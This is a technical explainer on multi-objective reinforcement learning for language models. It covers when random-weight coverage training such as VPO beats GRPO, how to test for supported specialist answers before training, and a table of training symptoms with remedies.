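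2. Several supported solutions exist, and each wins a fair share of the drawn weightings. A specialist that wins one draw in a thousand hardly affects the reward, which is a common problem when uniform weights cover dozens of tests. The check is to count wins over many draws from the distribution that training will use.

3. The policy has something to vary by. This can be a weighting in its input, the answers it has already written, or its own randomness. If the policy receives weights, the check is a sweep over them. Otherwise, look at small groups of answers. On MuSiQue, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found at least two different reward vectors in 85 percent of VPO's three-answer outputs, but in only 11 percent of groups of three GRPO samples. For the untrained model the figure was 45 percent.

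4. The training signal rewards the best of a set, or uses the same weighting that the policy receives. Otherwise the averaging identity applies. Two hand-made sets are enough to test the reward code, since A, B and C together should earn more than three copies of C. If the code uses only the best score at equal weights, the two sets tie. If it adds up the scores at equal weights, the three copies win by 2.10 to 1.70.

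5. There are enough places in the set, or enough samples. With two places the best set in the running example omits C, and with few samples ROSA's best policy never writes the rarest specialist. The check is to calculate how the best possible set score grows with the size of the set.

6. Exploration finds the specialists, since training can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes. If a specialist makes up 5 percent of the model's answers, a group of 24 contains at least one 71 percent of the time. At 1 percent, this falls to 21 percent. The model can also lose a specialist later, as the learners of Shah and Jeewa did, so it helps to record the best score on each component throughout training.

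Training a separate policy for each weighting meets the third and fourth conditions, because each policy has its own fixed reward. This approach still needs reward components that disagree and a model that can find the specialists.

### Correlation between the components

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured disagreement between reward components by their correlation. For each task, they pooled the reward vectors of all answers to all test prompts, calculated the correlation for every pair of components, and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 means two components rise and fall together exactly.

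| Task | Correlation, VPO | Correlation, GRPO | best@16, VPO | best@16, GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.593 | 0.432 | +0.161 |
| MuSiQue | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.820 | 0.724 | +0.096 |
| EUREQA | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.267 | 0.231 | +0.036 |
| ToolRL | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.951 | 0.924 | +0.027 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.767 | 0.772 | −0.004 |

(The researchers calculated the gains before rounding the scores.)

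The two tasks with the highest correlations had the smallest gains, which fits the idea that agreement leaves little room for specialists. But among the other three tasks, the gain rises with the correlation, from EUREQA to MuSiQue to Maze. Across all five tasks, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.6, and unrelated columns would give a value at least this negative about 18 percent of the time. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues present the pattern only as an observation.

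The tasks also differ in model, training length and room for improvement. GRPO already scored 0.924 on ToolRL, so VPO could gain at most 0.076. It gained about a third of that, the same proportion as on MuSiQue.

Another problem is that the correlations were measured after training, which changes the answers. On ToolRL, the correlation between the same four reward components was 0.86 for VPO and 0.62 for GRPO. VPO's answers on this task were also far apart, with a mean distance of 1.297 between reward vectors. Some were probably good on nearly every component and others poor on nearly all of them. If so, specialists contributed little to VPO's gain on ToolRL.

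### Why correlation can mislead

Correlation depends on all the answers in a pool, while the number of supported solutions depends only on the best ones. Suppose there are two components and two pools of ten answers each.

| Answers in the pool | Correlation | Supported solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Four (0, 0), three (1, 0.6), three (0.6, 1) | 0.73 | 2 |
| One (1, 1), four (1, 0), four (0, 1), one (0, 0) | −0.60 | 1 |

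In the top pool, the failures raise the correlation, but the other answers are specialists that each win half of the uniform draws. In the bottom pool, most answers are lopsided, but (1, 1) is at least as good as all of them on both components.

Something similar probably happened in the experiments. A Maze route that misses the exit scores zero on all four components, which raises the correlation between them even though the mazes force a choice between gold and diamonds. EUREQA has the lowest correlation of the five tasks, but its correct answer names all five hidden entities and is therefore best under every weighting. The components' rankings conflict only for wrong or incomplete answers.

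Pooling across prompts adds another distortion. Suppose the answers to an easy prompt score (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and the answers to a hard one score (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). The components are perfectly negatively correlated within each prompt, but the pooled correlation is 0.88 because it mostly reflects which prompt is easier. Calculating the correlation within each prompt removes this distortion, but not the one from failed answers.

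In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012), Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues built artificial combinatorial optimisation problems with controlled correlation between objectives, then scored all 262,144 possible solutions of each problem. Problems with higher correlation had fewer Pareto-optimal solutions and fewer supported ones, but a larger share of their Pareto-optimal solutions were supported. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also reports fewer Pareto-optimal solutions at higher correlations.

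The number of objectives mattered about as much as the correlation between them. In Verel and colleagues' problems, at a correlation of 0.9, about one solution in 100,000 was Pareto-optimal with two objectives, and about one in 10,000 with five. The number of specialists can therefore differ greatly at the same correlation. These problems were also random, whereas a programming task usually has a perfect answer that removes the conflict between objectives.

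### UltraFeedback, where the components nearly agree

On UltraFeedback, the reward model ArmoRM scores each response on overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B once with each of five methods and tested the resulting models on 200 new prompts, with the overall score as the only target.

| Method | best@1 | best@5 | best@10 | best@20 | best@50 |
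|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer per sample | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.779 |
| GDPO | 0.737 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.776 |
| GRPO with weights in the prompt | 0.727 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.767 |
| Multi-answer training, fixed reward | 0.730 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

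VPO's score rose the most as the number of candidates increased from one to 50, by 0.076 compared with 0.038 for GRPO. But VPO started with the lowest score of any trained method, level with the untrained model, and never overtook GRPO. A steep rise with more candidates isn't by itself evidence of useful coverage, because it can come from a poor average answer.

A plausible explanation for the low start is that, when the components agree, one of the three answers in an output is best under nearly every weighting. VPO's reward then hardly depends on the other two, so training does little to improve them. Multi-answer training under a fixed reward adds up the scores of all three, so each answer affects the reward, and the average candidate from this method scored 0.730.

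The differences at 50 candidates are too small to rank the methods, since each was trained only once. But GRPO is the sensible choice on a task like this one, because it does as well as VPO with many candidates, does better with one, and doesn't require three answers per output.

### A test before training

Counting the supported solutions among the untrained model's answers addresses the conditions more directly than correlation does.

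1. Take about 100 training prompts and sample 30 answers to each, in the format that training will use.
2. Grade the answers and scale the components as training will. Merge answers with identical reward vectors, but record how often each vector occurred.
3. Draw 1,000 weightings from the training distribution and find the best answer under each.
4. For every winner, record its share of the draws and how far the pool's average best score falls without it.
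5. Calculate how much a set could gain over the best single answer:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max_y w \cdot r(y)\big] - \max_y \bar{w} \cdot r(y),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the mean weighting. In the running example, G is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09.

This takes 3,000 graded answers. VPO's training run on MuSiQue graded about 480,000.

Suppose a model writes 20 programs for one problem. The two components are again the share of large-input tests and the share of edge-case tests that a program passes. With uniform weights, the results are as follows.

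| Reward vector | Programs | Share of weightings won | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.15) | 2 | 40% | 0.048 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 3 | 40% | 0.024 |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 1 | 20% | 0.010 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0% | 0 |

The pool has three supported solutions. Its average best score is 0.67, and the best single program, (0.6, 0.6), scores 0.60 under the mean weighting, so G, the difference between the two scores, is 0.07. The most common working program, (0.7, 0.3), is Pareto-optimal but unsupported.

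The last column matters because a specialist's share of wins can exaggerate its value. The program at (0.2, 0.7) wins a fifth of the draws, but only narrowly, and removing it lowers the average by 0.01. A set of just two programs, (0.9, 0.15) and (0.6, 0.6), averages 0.66. An engineer could reasonably train for two answers here and give up the third, which the model rarely writes anyway.

Among the 11 programs in this pool that pass at least one test, the correlation between the components is −0.86, even though it is 0.57 across the whole pool.

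If most prompts have a single winner, random weights add little. If they have several winners but G is close to zero, the specialists exist but are hardly worth training for, which is probably the situation on UltraFeedback. A large G that depends on answers the model wrote only once or twice suggests that exploration is the main difficulty, and larger groups or a higher sampling temperature during training may help.

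The test can mislead in two ways. First, the pool may lack a perfect answer that training would later find. A reference solution, where one exists, is worth grading along with the pool. If it wins under every weighting, the specialists are useful only as steps towards it or as ways to try different ideas. Second, noisy graders create false specialists, because random errors make different answers win under different weightings. Grading everything twice removes most of this effect if one set of scores is used to choose the winners and the other to calculate G.

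The VPO experiments did not include such a test, so there is no known value of G above which coverage training helps. Short training runs with and without random weights are still the best evidence of whether it helps on a particular task.

### Policies that ignore or misread their weights

A conditioned policy can fail even when the task has good specialists. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that several earlier methods ended up with a single behaviour for all weightings on a simulated humanoid robot with two objectives. Its own method, D³PO, draws a second weighting w′ close to each training weighting w and adds the penalty

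$$\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, w)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s, w')\big) - \alpha\,\lVert w - w' \rVert_1\Big)^2,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the two weightings. The penalty is smallest when this difference is proportional to the distance between the weightings, so a policy that ignores its weights always pays it.

D³PO also applies the cap on policy changes to each objective separately, and only then weights and combines the objectives. On the humanoid, removing either the penalty or this delayed weighting brought back the single behaviour.

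The penalty also depends only on the size of the difference, so a policy could satisfy it by responding to its weights in the wrong direction. A sweep is therefore still necessary. de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained a conditioned version of PPO on the game Snake, and the policy responded wrongly to some of its weights. The rank correlation between weight and return was 0.96 for the death objective, −0.16 for food and −0.66 for corpses. On Tetris, all three correlations were about 0.7 or higher. An average over objectives would hide cases where a policy follows one weight well but gets another backwards.

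Expected utility can't replace the sweep, because a policy can score well without responding to the weights. On a battle-arena game, ordinary PPO had an expected utility of 2.31 and the conditioned policy 1.69. PPO never received the weights and scored higher because it was better at the game.

Relabelling can narrow the range of weightings a policy learns from. Some methods relabel each finished episode with the trade-off the agent achieved, as if the user had requested it. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Its episodes all end with much the same trade-off, so the relabelled training data covers only a narrow cluster of weightings. Envelope Q-learning avoids this by drawing fresh weightings.

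### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Several of these failures are visible during training if the trainer records each reward component separately. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The reward for short answers reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the reward for correct answers fell, a drop that a graph of the total reward could have hidden.

The spread of reward vectors can also be misleading. In VPO's training logs, a repeated answer counts as a vector of zeros, so three identical answers worth (0.7, 0.7) would appear as one good answer and two failures, with a large distance between them. Calculating the spread before setting repeats to zero avoids this.

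A drop in single-attempt quality is different because it is often an expected result of training for coverage. It is a problem if users see only one answer, or if the best of the k candidates the system will draw hasn't improved.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | One answer is best under every weighting; the trainer scores each answer separately; the model never writes the specialists | Run the test before training and the check with hand-made sets; use larger groups or a higher sampling temperature; keep ordinary training if one answer really is best |
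| Ignored weights | Training was too short; each prompt kept one fixed weighting; relabelling narrowed the range; the objectives agree | Draw fresh weightings for each prompt; train longer; try a mixture of adapters or a diversity penalty; repeat the sweep |
| Only extreme answers | Most draws fall near the corners; the set has too few places; the compromises are unsupported | Raise the Dirichlet parameter; add places; use a Chebyshev function |
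| Diverse but poor answers | The reward pays for difference itself; formatting errors inflate the spread; the model has not yet learned the task | Reward only improvements in the best task score; count distinct competent answers; train longer |
| One component dominating | It varies more than the others, or is much easier to satisfy | Rescale the components; grant the easy reward only when the answer meets the hard one |
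| Falling single-attempt quality | The set reward ignores the order of answers and the quality of those that never win; the components agree, so coverage adds nothing | Compare best@k at the k the system will use; add a bonus for the first answer; return to GRPO if users see one answer |
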